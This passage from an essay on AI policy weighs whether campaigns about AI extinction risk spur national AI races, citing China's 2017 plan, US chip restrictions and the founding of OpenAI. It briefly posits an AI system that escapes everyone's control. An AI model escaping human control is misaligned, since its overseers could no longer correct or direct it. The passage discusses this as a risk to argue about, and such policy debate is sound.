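Campaigners answer that governments were competing long before any mass campaign. In 2017, China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The US restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out and long before most politicians had heard of extinction risk. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, so the US and Chinese governments are unlikely to learn from another warning that the technology is valuable.

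They also say that the warning, properly understood, removes the reason to race, because a system that escapes everyone's control, unlike a weapon that obeys its owner, gives no advantage to whoever builds it first. The founding of OpenAI is evidence against relying on this argument. Altman and Musk understood the danger but still thought their own laboratory would handle it better, and a government could make the same mistake.

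The objection was probably strongest around 2015, when a few entrepreneurs could still start a race by themselves. It is weaker now for the US and China, but it still matters for countries that have money and no leading AI company, especially since the US government cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. A campaign that tells these countries' leaders only how powerful AI will become could persuade them to build their own, so the campaign also has to convince them that they could not control it.
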